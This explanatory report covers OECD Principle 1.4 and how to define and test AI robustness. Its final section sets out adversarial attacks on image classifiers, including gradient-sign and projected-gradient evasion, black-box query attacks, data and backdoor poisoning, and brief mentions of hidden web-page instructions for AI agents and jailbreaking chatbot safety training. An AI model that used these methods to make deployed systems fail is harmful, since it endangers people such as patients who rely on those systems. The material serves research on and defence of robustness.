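# Adversarial robustness and cross-domain performance as requirements for AI systems under the OECD principles

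## What do the OECD principles ask for, and whom do they bind?

The OECD AI Principles are standards that governments have agreed on for the development and use of artificial intelligence. They form the core of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which has 38 member countries, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024. The OECD describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it at their Osaka summit in June 2019. The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations on government policy. The fourth principle, numbered 1.4, concerns robustness, security and safety.

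Two engineering problems fall under that principle. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail, for example by altering an image so that the system misreads it. Cross-domain performance is how well a system works outside the setting it was developed in, such as in another hospital, country or language, or with another type of camera. A system can pass its developer's tests and still be vulnerable to attack or perform poorly in a new setting.

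### The wording of Principle 1.4

Under paragraph (a), AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should "function appropriately" and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". Those are two separate demands. Software that sorts job applications and begins to misread CVs from abroad puts nobody in physical danger, but it no longer functions appropriately. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk is acceptable. The OECD's explanatory page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* notes that consumer protection law already identifies what an unreasonable safety risk is, and leaves governments to determine how far such law applies to AI.

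Paragraph (b) calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or decommission a system safely if it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. Overriding a system means cancelling its output or taking control away from it, as a driver does by grabbing the wheel of a self-driving car. Repairing it means correcting the fault and keeping the system. Decommissioning it means retiring it, which takes some care where other people or machines depend on it. None of these helps unless somebody notices the failure first, so the paragraph presupposes monitoring, although it does not mention it. Paragraph (c), on the integrity of information, has little bearing on either engineering problem.

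The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Explaining how such a system fails requires a few machine-learning terms that the OECD does not define. A *model* is the part of the system that does the inferring. It is a mathematical function containing numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large collection of examples, the *training data*. A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as an X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A *language model* predicts how a text continues, piece by piece, and with further training it can answer questions and write programs. An *agent* is a system in which a model, now usually a language model, chooses and carries out actions, such as opening web pages or sending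 email.

Developers measure a model on *test data*, examples kept out of training. How well the result predicts later performance depends on the *data distribution*, the overall pattern of which kinds of case turn up and how often. Suppose a developer collects X-rays from one hospital, trains a classifier on four fifths of them and tests it on the rest. Both portions come from the same distribution, so the score is a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on further X-rays from that hospital. It does not estimate how the classifier will do at a second hospital with older machines and sicker patients, or on an image that somebody has doctored.

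### What changed between 2019 and 2024

Paragraph (a) originally ended with "unreasonable safety risk". Security appeared in the heading and the opening words, but not among the risks that a system should not pose. The OECD revised only the definition of an AI system in November 2023, then revised the principles themselves on 3 May 2024.

| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable risks in 1.4(a) | Safety | Safety and security |
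| Override, repair, decommissioning | No provision of its own | 1.4(b) |
| Traceability | 1.4(b) | 1.5(b) |
| Risk management | 1.4(c) | 1.5(c) |
| Misuse | 1.4(a) | 1.4(a), and safeguards in 1.2(b) |
| Information integrity | No provision | 1.4(c) |

Traceability means keeping records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system so that people can later work out why it produced what it did. The OECD (2024) explained in its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* that it moved traceability and risk management to Principle 1.5, on accountability, because they apply to all the principles and to every phase of a system's life. The report also cites the debate about humans losing control over AI systems as a reason for amending Principle 1.4, which fits the new paragraph on override. That debate was a key topic at the AI Safety Summit that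 the United Kingdom convened in November 2023.

The OECD's explanatory page gives the 2024 wording at the top, but further down it still presents traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep a system robust, safe and secure under 1.4. Those clauses are now under 1.5. The move affects citations more than substance, because the Council asks readers to treat the principles as complementary and to consider them as a whole.

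### Who has to comply

The OECD principles are a Recommendation, which is "not legally binding". An OECD Decision, by contrast, binds every member country except those that abstain. The OECD calls a Recommendation a political commitment and expects the governments behind it, known as Adherents, to do their best to put it into practice. At the end of 2023, the Adherents were the 38 OECD members and eight other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the 2024 revision, counts 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the same total.

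The Council also calls on "AI actors" to implement the principles according to their roles, without requiring them to sign anything. AI actors are "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle", which runs from planning and data collection through testing and deployment to retirement. The company that trains an X-ray classifier, the contractor that adapts it and the hospital that runs it are all AI actors. The patient is a stakeholder, the OECD's wider term for anyone whom a system involves or affects.

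Principle 1.4(a) does not assign the work to any particular AI actor, as its grammatical subject is "AI systems". Responsibility is covered in Principle 1.5(a), under which AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems, depending on their roles, the context and the state of the art. This leaves open whether the developer or the hospital should test the classifier against tampered images.

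In its blog post, the OECD defends the non-binding form on the grounds that each government can fit the principles to its own conditions at a manageable pace, and that adoption is still a strong commitment to act. The examples of government action in the implementation report allow a rough check on that claim for Principle 1.4. They include Canada's impact assessments for automated decisions in federal institutions, Türkiye's planned national data inventory, and laws on self-driving cars in Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom. These show that governments have acted on the principle, but none, as the OECD describes them, requires testing a system against attackers or on data from a new setting. Legal duties to do such testing come from statutes such as the European Union's AI Act.

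### From the wording to the two requirements

The words "adversarial" and "domain" do not appear in the Recommendation. "Datasets" appears once in the five principles, under traceability in 1.5(b), and again in the advice to governments, where the OECD encourages investment in representative open datasets. Applying Principle 1.4 to adversarial robustness and cross-domain performance therefore requires interpretation.

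The term most obviously relevant to attacks is "foreseeable misuse", but it fits some attacks better than others. Researchers publish methods for fooling models, so a developer who gives strangers access to a system can foresee that some of them will try those methods. However, the OECD's 2024 report gives as examples of intentional misuse people who exploit AI systems for cyber-attacks or disinformation. The system may then work exactly as its developer built it, and the harm lies in how it is used, whereas an adversarial attack makes the system itself behave wrongly. The two overlap when a user bypasses a chatbot's safety training to get help with a crime, but an attacker who makes a classifier miss a tumour is not misusing the classifier in any ordinary sense.

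"Other adverse conditions" covers that attacker better. The OECD's own page describes robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks". An attack on a model is a digital security risk, and paragraph (a) itself has included unreasonable security risks since 2024, so it is fairly safe to read the principle as covering such attacks.

The case for cross-domain performance rests mostly on "foreseeable use". A firm that sells its X-ray classifier to forty hospitals can foresee forty sets of machines and patients, and for the second hospital this is normal use. Fog, a failing sensor or a sudden change in who falls ill would come under "other adverse conditions". The phrase "throughout their entire lifecycle" extends the requirement over time, so a system that worked in its first year should also work in its fifth, when the data may look different.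 The OECD's explanatory page adds some support by suggesting risk management for systems used for purposes other than the original one, though a new purpose is not quite the same as a new place. Nothing in the Recommendation matches cross-domain performance as closely as "digital security risks" matches adversarial robustness.

Neither derivation produces a test that a system could pass or fail. The OECD does not define "foreseeable", so an attack that nobody has yet published may fall outside the principle. It also doesn't specify how much accuracy a system may lose before it ceases to function appropriately, or demand equal performance everywhere. A developer could argue that a classifier functions appropriately in an unfamiliar hospital if it detects that the images look wrong and passes them to a radiologist. Requiring developers to test against particular attacks, use particular outside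 datasets or reach a minimum score may be sensible, but it goes beyond the text.

Some compliance websites go beyond the official text without telling their readers. The Art of Service's *OECD AI Principles OECDAI-3* adds "Adversarial Attack Protection" to the title of Principle 1.4 and mixes auditability and logging into its wording. Agent Liability claims in a guide for operators that the 2024 revision created a new principle on security against adversarial manipulation, but the revision left the number of principles at five.

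### The 2026 guidance for companies

In February 2026, the OECD published more concrete advice in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means looking for harm that a company might cause or contribute to, then acting on what it finds. The guidance supports both the AI Recommendation and the OECD's older Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Its six steps are to adopt policies, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, communicate, and remedy the damage.

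Under the guidance's second step, companies that build, deploy or operate AI should identify risks to robustness and security, "for example through mathematical guarantees or adversarial robustness testing". A mathematical guarantee is a proof that a model's output will not change for any input within a stated range, and adversarial testing means attacking the system to see what happens. The guidance also says an assessor should ask how much the attacker knows, from nothing to the full model and its training data, whether the attack comes during training or once the model is in use, and whether the attacker only observes or actively interferes. It also mentions data poisoning, in which somebody manipulates the training data to change how the model behaves.

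Under the third step, the OECD suggests red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, "where commensurate with the risk". It also suggests securing the model's weights against theft and monitoring for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data or the model's behaviour. Companies that use AI in their own products could also run independent tests, including red teaming, where technically feasible.

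The OECD's advice on new settings is less detailed and more scattered than its advice on attacks. It says companies should review their risks when they start to operate in a new country, track performance under conditions similar to those of deployment, and publish a system's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". This supports the cross-domain requirement more firmly than the Recommendation does. But the OECD names a kind of test to run beforehand for attacks, and no equivalent for a change of setting, such as a trial on data from a hospital not involved in development.

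All of this is voluntary. The OECD presents the suggestions as practical examples that will not suit every situation, scales its expectations to a company's size and resources, and warns against relying on the guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance. The one route for complaints is through the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, under which any individual or organisation can bring a case against a company to a National Contact Point, an office that each government maintains. The office offers mediation, must publish a closing statement and can make recommendations. The OECD expects these offices to find the AI guidance useful in handling alleged violations, so a company that ignored it could have to explain why.

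OECD Watch, a civil society network that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed with the guidance. It credits the OECD with applying all six steps to AI and with insisting that companies consult the people their systems affect. Its main objection is that the guidance does not set out the many human and environmental risks of AI and explain them with examples. It also says the OECD overlooks governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. The OECD says it took a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen" because views of the risks keep changing, later research can fill in the detail, and each company should work out its own priorities.

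The OECD's choice has some merit for robustness, because a list of attacks written in 2019 would probably not have included instructions hidden in a web page for an AI agent to read. The drawback is that a company decides for itself whether attackers, or a move to new hospitals, are among its most significant risks. If it decides they are not, an outsider will find little in the guidance to prove it wrong.

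The guidance refers companies that need a testing tool to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an online collection of software, guidelines and measures. The OECD states in a disclaimer that the tools are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries", but elsewhere on the same page it says that its Secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity. It probably means that staff check the description of a tool, not whether the tool works. Anyone can submit an entry, and a program also collects popular software projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. The page gives the cutoff as the top tenth by popularity in one passage and the top hundredth in another. ChatGPT fills in some of the classification, which the OECD says it then reviews. For the GitHub entries, a listing is evidence that many programmers have copied or bookmarked the tool, but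 companies have to find out for themselves whether it measures robustness well.

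## What exactly does it mean to call an AI system robust?

In everyday engineering, a robust machine keeps working when conditions get worse. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness much more ambitiously for AI. In a technical report on neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI systems, they describe it as an AI system's ability to maintain its normal level of performance "under any circumstances" (ISO/IEC, 2021). Performance here means how well the system does its task, although software engineers normally use the word for speed. According to the software-quality website arc42, a related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, uses "functional correctness" instead.

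### A definition that no system can meet

A note to the definition includes hardware failure among "any circumstances". Taken literally, the definition would require an X-ray classifier to read a black image from a broken detector as accurately as a clear one. Neither a classifier nor a radiologist could do this, because a black image contains no information about the patient's lungs.

The definition fails in less extreme cases too. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness, that every model performs worse under some conditions of use. Suppose a classifier misses 8 in every 100 pneumonia cases at the hospital where its developer tested it. At a hospital whose pneumonia patients all resembled those eight, it would miss nearly all of them. An error rate depends on the mix of cases, and "any circumstances" includes the worst possible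 mix.

A robustness requirement can be impossible to meet even if it covers only very small changes. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers the requirement that a classifier must never change its answer when an image changes by less than some fixed amount. An X-ray that shows pneumonia can be turned into one of a healthy chest through a series of steps, each smaller than that amount. The classifier must give each image the same answer as the one before it, so if it calls the first image pneumonia, it must also call the healthy chest pneumonia. By the same reasoning, it must give every X-ray the same answer.

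The proof assumes that realistic images fill the whole path between the two X-rays. If images of sick and healthy chests formed two groups separated by a wide gap, a classifier could meet the requirement. But pneumonia can be faint, so such a gap seems unlikely. Hornischer also considers letting the protected distance shrink near the borderline, but the distance can then be so small that a typical neural network counts as robust no matter how badly it is trained. He finds it more promising to require that the classifier give the same answer for most similar images rather than all of them.

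Other definitions are more modest. *Robustness (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, includes a 2010 definition that refers to "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, refers to "a variety of circumstances". This is achievable but doesn't specify which circumstances.

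ISO and IEC don't apply their own wording literally. In their 2021 report, they treat the evaluation of robustness as specific to each case and warn that tests are unlikely to cover enough inputs to guarantee anything. They repeat "any circumstances" in a draft standard on statistical testing (ISO/IEC, 2025), but they also make robustness testable by telling developers to specify the intended domain, the disturbances the system should withstand and the thresholds it must meet, and to justify the thresholds.

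### Robust in what respect, and against what?

Freiesleben and Grote split robustness into four parts. The *target* is whatever should stay stable, such as the share of pneumonia cases that a classifier detects. The *modifier* is whatever changes, such as the hospital that supplies the images. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "domain" usually means a setting with its own data, such as one hospital.) They also give the definition as a formula:

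$$d\big(T,\; T_{do(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in D$$

The formula means that making any change *m* in the range *D* would move the target *T* by a distance of at most α, the tolerance. The "do" comes from the theory of causation and marks a deliberate intervention. Nobody has to carry out every change, as long as the target would stay within the tolerance if they did. Because the condition must hold for all changes in the range, a single change that pushes the target beyond the tolerance defeats the claim, even if that change is improbable.

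The right tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a system that supports clinical decisions much less variation than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, put the same idea as two questions for a tester: robustness *of what*, and robustness *to what*? Answering the first means choosing a metric, which depends on which mistakes matter. A video filter for children should let through as few harmful videos as possible, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a camera system if it catches most shoplifters. They reject goals such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague an answer to the second question, because a model may cope with many kinds of image from its own field and fail completely on images from another.

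Two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images illustrate two kinds of robustness. In one, researchers trained a model to recognise kidney cancer in tissue images and subjected it to six kinds of adversarial attack. In the other, they trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies used the same score, which measures how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones, to compare performance before and after the change. But a perfect score on the American X-rays would not show that the tuberculosis model could withstand an adversarial attack.

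A *robustness claim* puts the answers to both questions into one statement. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, describe it as a statement that a particular system, or one part of it, will go on behaving acceptably in conditions that the claim spells out, with criteria for judging what is acceptable. Combined with Freiesleben and Grote's tolerance, this gives a form that a tester can fill in:

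> For every change in range C, system S loses no more than tolerance T on metric M, compared with its result under baseline conditions B.

A claim of robustness needs to name the system because a claim about a model does not automatically cover the software around it. A hospital's image server might compress each X-ray before the model receives it, and a test of the model alone would miss the effect of that compression. Leaving out the range of changes the claim covers is worse, because evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to another.

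### Four claims about one X-ray classifier

Suppose the pneumonia classifier's developer trained and tested it at one hospital, where it misses 8% of pneumonia cases. All figures in this example are invented. The metric in each claim is the miss rate, the share of pneumonia X-rays that the classifier labels "no pneumonia".

| Claim | Permitted changes | Metric | Tolerated rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
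| Sensor noise | Random speckle, up to the level of the oldest supported detector | Miss rate on the noisy images | 2 points | 9%: holds |
| New hospital | Images from five hospitals that played no part in development | Highest miss rate among the five | 4 points | 21%: fails |
| New patient group | Patients over 80, who were rare in the training data | Miss rate in that group | 3 points | 10%: holds |
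| Manipulated image | An attacker who knows the model alters each pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range | Miss rate after the most damaging permitted alteration | 5 points | 74%: fails |

This classifier is robust to sensor noise and to older patients, within the stated tolerances, but not to a change of hospital or to tampering. A brochure that called it "robust" after the noise test would be accurate about that row of the table but would mislead readers about the rows for hospital change and tampering.

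Small changes to pixels affect a classifier more when an attacker chooses them than when they are random. Random noise pushes the pixels in no particular direction, so its effects on the classifier largely cancel out. An attacker chooses the direction for each pixel so that the effects add up.

### Three ways to count errors

The claims refer to three kinds of error. In the formulas below, *f* is the classifier, *x* an X-ray and *y* the correct label. The loss ℓ is 1 if the classifier's label is wrong and 0 if it is right.

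**Expected error** is the ordinary error rate on one data distribution *P*:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The formula gives the classifier's average error rate on X-rays drawn at random, with their correct labels, from *P*. If *P* consists of the pneumonia X-rays at the first hospital, the rate is 8%. A developer never sees the whole distribution, so they estimate the rate from test data. The claims about noise and age use the same formula, but *P* consists of speckled images for the first and X-rays of patients over 80 for the second.

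Expected error on *P* doesn't measure performance on other distributions, and because it is an average, it can be low even when error on a subgroup is high. If one pneumonia patient in twenty is over 80, a classifier could miss half of these patients and they would add only 2.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate, so the age group needs its own claim. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) treat good performance on data like the training data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

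**Adversarial error** takes the worst permitted change to each input:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

Adversarial error is the share of X-rays for which the classifier gets at least one version in the permitted set *U(x)* wrong. The set includes the unaltered image, so adversarial error can never be lower than expected error. In the example, adversarial error is 74%. No tester can try every version, so testers use a program to search for versions that cause errors, and the measured figure is too low if the program misses them.

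The meaning of a good result depends on *U(x)*, the set of permitted changes. If *U(x)* only allows each pixel to change by 1%, a good result gives no assurance against an attacker who pastes a white label into the corner of the image. The formula also keeps the correct classification fixed, which makes sense only if the permitted changes are too small to alter what the X-ray shows. Users may not know exactly which changes to guard against. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) addresses this problem in a mathematical study of learning.

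Adversarial error also doesn't account for how likely a change is. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that adversarial examples are insufficient for judging real-world robustness. It defines an adversarial example as the closest input to which the model gives a different answer. A hospital that knows how close that input is still doesn't know how often ordinary noise will produce something like it. In the X-ray example, the gap is between 9% and 74%.

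**Worst-domain error** takes the highest error over a set of domains *E*, in the sense of settings with their own data:

$$R_{\text{dom}}(f) = \max_{e\in E}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The worst-domain error is the highest of the expected errors calculated separately for each domain *e*. It applies the "for all" in Freiesleben and Grote's definition to a list of hospitals. Suppose the miss rates at the five hospitals are 8%, 9%, 9%, 11% and 21%. The worst-domain error is 21%, so the claim fails. The average is 11.6%, a rise of only 3.6 points, so a developer who reported the average instead would pass.

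The maximum covers only the hospitals on the list, and a sixth could be worse than all five. It also doesn't account for how many patients each hospital treats. A small hospital with twenty pneumonia X-rays can come out worst by chance, and another may come out worst because it has harder cases, which radiologists would miss more often too.

The last two formulas differ in where "max" appears. In adversarial error it is inside the average, because an attacker can choose a different alteration for each X-ray. In worst-domain error it is outside, because all the X-rays in a hospital come from that hospital's machines and patients. A developer who worries about tampering at a new hospital needs to know the error when both problems occur together. Measuring it requires running the attack on the new hospital's images, because it cannot be calculated from 21% and 74%.

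### How robustness differs from accuracy, reliability, security and safety

NIST defines accuracy as closeness to the truth, while robustness concerns how much a result changes when the data change. The more robust of two systems can therefore be the less accurate one. For example, classifier A might miss 5% of pneumonia cases at its first hospital and 11% at a second, while classifier B misses 14% and 15%. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that divides accuracy on changed data by accuracy on the original data. Applied to the share of cases detected, it gives A about 0.94 and B about 0.99. B is more robust, but most doctors would want A because it detects more of the pneumonia cases at both hospitals.

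A more extreme example is a classifier that labels every image "pneumonia". It never misses a case, however the image is changed, and it would pass all four claims in the table while sending every healthy patient for treatment. A useful claim therefore needs to set a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on how far performance can drop, and in this case it also needs to cap false alarms. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that measuring robustness through accuracy lacks a theoretical justification. But a hospital still needs to know how many patients the system will misdiagnose, so measuring accuracy on changed data is hard to avoid.

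*Reliability* means performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Our classifier might run for five years at its first hospital without a fault and still do badly at the second, so it would be reliable at the first but not robust to the move. A detector that slowly wears out is a harder case. If the requirement covers five years with an ageing detector, wear is one of the given conditions and a rising miss rate is a reliability failure. If the requirement is for performance with a detector in good order, the same rise is a failure of robustness to wear. ISO/IEC 25059 avoids a sharp boundary by making robustness part of reliability.

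*Security* covers protection against unauthorised access and use. Stealing a copy of the model from the developer's server breaches its security but doesn't change its performance. Altering an X-ray before submitting it through the normal upload page is harder to classify, because every password and firewall may have worked as intended. NIST lists adversarial examples among common security concerns, and they are also the standard test of adversarial robustness, so the manipulated-image claim belongs under both security and robustness.

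*Safety* is about harm. A classifier with a steady 8% miss rate in every hospital is robust, but it becomes dangerous if radiologists stop checking the X-rays it clears. Conversely, a classifier that passes every image to a radiologist at an unfamiliar hospital harms no patient, but it has stopped doing its job. It is not robust if the target is the share of X-rays it reads without help, but it may be if the target is the combined miss rate of classifier and radiologist. NIST's concept of robustness covers both maintaining performance and minimising harm to people in unexpected settings, so a claim of robustness should state which of the two it means.

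### Can a provider simply choose an easy claim?

If robustness is always relative to a chosen range of changes, a provider can choose changes that its system already handles. The developer of the X-ray classifier could publish the noise result and leave out the other hospitals. It could also include the hospitals but report only their average, or raise the tolerance to 15 points after seeing the 21%. Tamponi and colleagues favour a context-dependent definition but warn that vague standards leave too much room for arbitrary choices.

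Going back to a definition that covers "any circumstances" would not help, because nobody can test everything. A provider using that definition would still pick a few tests, and a buyer or regulator could not tell from the wording which ones. A written claim at least lets them see what is missing.

The range of changes that a robustness claim covers has to follow from the foreseeable conditions of use, so the provider can't choose it freely. Principle 1.4 refers to "foreseeable use or misuse", and the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks. A robustness claim about sensor noise alone is therefore incomplete for a classifier that its developer plans to sell to other hospitals. The duty to consider manipulated images depends more on the setting. Inside a hospital, few people have both the access and a motive to alter an X-ray.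 If an insurer uses the same classifier to check insurance claims that customers upload, some customers could gain money from a false result, so robustness to manipulated images becomes hard to leave out.

This reply deals with the range of changes better than with the tolerance. Foreseeing use in a second hospital does not determine whether a rise of 4 points is acceptable there. The ISO/IEC draft would at least rule out moving the threshold after a bad result, since developers have to set and justify thresholds before the validation stage. They could still justify a lenient threshold in advance. The threshold ought to be based on the consequences, such as how many more patients would go home untreated and how ill they would become, and doctors know more about those than the provider does.

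Considering only foreseeable uses also leaves a gap, because NIST extends robustness to uses that nobody initially anticipated. A provider cannot write a precise claim about those uses, but it can promise and test a fallback, such as passing unfamiliar images to a radiologist. But the test shows only that the classifier recognises the kinds of unfamiliar image that somebody thought to include.

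## How can an attacker make a working system fail?

The 74% miss rate on manipulated X-rays assumes an attacker who knows the classifier and can alter each pixel by up to 1% of the brightness range. A different attacker would produce a different rate. A *threat model* states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. No classifier withstands an attacker with unlimited powers, who can overwrite the model itself. But a developer who never specified the attacker's powers can dismiss any successful attack as unfair.

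### What the attacker knows and controls

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks, classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's internal numbers and its training data. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the answers. A *grey-box* attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the type of model but not its internal numbers. A policyholder who uploads X-rays to an insurer's website is a black-box attacker, while a former employee who kept a copy of the classifier is close to a white-box one.

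Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Testers often assume a white-box attacker anyway, because a system that withstands someone with full knowledge of it should also withstand someone with less. Carlini and colleagues add that developers should not rely on keeping a defence's design secret, a principle cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century.

An attacker may want to stop the system from serving anyone, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. Extracting private information, like stealing a model, breaches security but is not a failure of robustness. The table shows the main attacks on performance, with the X-ray classifier as the target.

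| Attack | Stage | What the attacker controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | The input | Alters an X-ray so that the classifier misses pneumonia |
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Adds mislabelled X-rays to the training collection |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training and use | Part of the training data, and later the input | Makes the classifier learn to answer "no pneumonia" whenever a small mark appears, then adds the mark |
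| Model poisoning | Training | The model's internal numbers | Supplies a tampered model that the developer builds on |
| Energy-latency attack | Use | The ability to submit inputs | Submits images that take unusually long to process |

### How tiny changes fool an image classifier

By 2004, researchers had shown that people could construct emails to slip past simple statistical spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found the same weakness in neural networks. One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from the expectation that a good image classifier would ignore changes too small to see, since such changes never turn one object into another. They tested this by looking for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that would make the classifier *f* output a wrong label *l* of their choice:

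$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here ‖r‖₂ is the overall size of the change, and all *m* pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is too hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. This worked for every image they tried, on every network. Changes averaging about 0.0065 on that scale made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label photographs of quite different things "ostrich". They called the altered images *adversarial examples*.

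The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits by about 0.058 per pixel, with changes chosen for one small network, and that network misclassified all of them. Random noise about five times as large made it misclassify only 5%.

Their search needed a lot of computing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. To train a network, a developer repeatedly calculates a *gradient*, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small increase in each of its internal numbers. The same calculation can show how the error would respond to a small increase in each pixel value. The *fast gradient sign method* keeps only the sign of each response:

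$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

*J* measures how far the output is from the correct label *y*, and θ stands for the model's internal numbers. The attack brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount ε, whichever increases the error. When ε was 0.25, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can see a change of this size but have no trouble reading the digits.

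A single step can miss, because the best direction in a neural network changes as the image changes. *Projected gradient descent*, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard attack for evaluating defences, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

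The step size is α. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π puts it back at the limit. Madry and colleagues, who developed the method, started it from many random points near each image and found that the runs ended at similar levels of error. They argued from this that no attack using gradients alone would be stronger, as *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts. Their evidence is experimental and does not prove the claim. Even a white-box search can miss adversarial examples, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses.

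An attacker needs the model's internal numbers to calculate a gradient directly. A black-box attacker, who lacks them, can estimate the gradient by submitting slightly different images and comparing the confidence scores. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also train a substitute model, create adversarial examples that fool it, and submit them to the real system. This works because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, though not dependably. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on digits, images altered to fool one model caused error rates of 2% to 87% in others.

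### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start their explanation of adversarial examples with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A linear classifier for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker shifts each value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record.

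If the attacker gives each shift the same sign as its weight, every shift raises the score, and the total is

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the signs are random, the average change is zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.015$$

The attack and the random noise change every value in the image by the same amount, but the attack shifts the classifier's score about 388 times as much as typical noise does. Suppose a positive score means pneumonia and the classifier converts scores into probabilities with the logistic function. It then gives an image with a score of −3 a 5% probability of pneumonia. The attack raises the score to 2.9, and the probability to about 95%, while random noise leaves the probability at 5%.

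The effect depends on the number of inputs. For a digit image with 784 values, the same weights and shifts would move the score by only 0.03. A model with more inputs may have smaller weights, but they cancel the effect only if they shrink as fast as the number of inputs grows.

Neural networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough, because developers build them from nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Their main evidence is that a method derived from the linear case works on many kinds of network. They also trained networks on digits with random noise added to every pixel. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial images, about the same as a network trained without noise, as one would expect if random changes barely affect the score.

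### Patterns that people do not use

Near-linearity accounts for the size of the effect, but it does not explain what the weights respond to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the problem to the training data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as how furry an animal looks. For a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robustly useful* if it still does after the worst permitted change δ:

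$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

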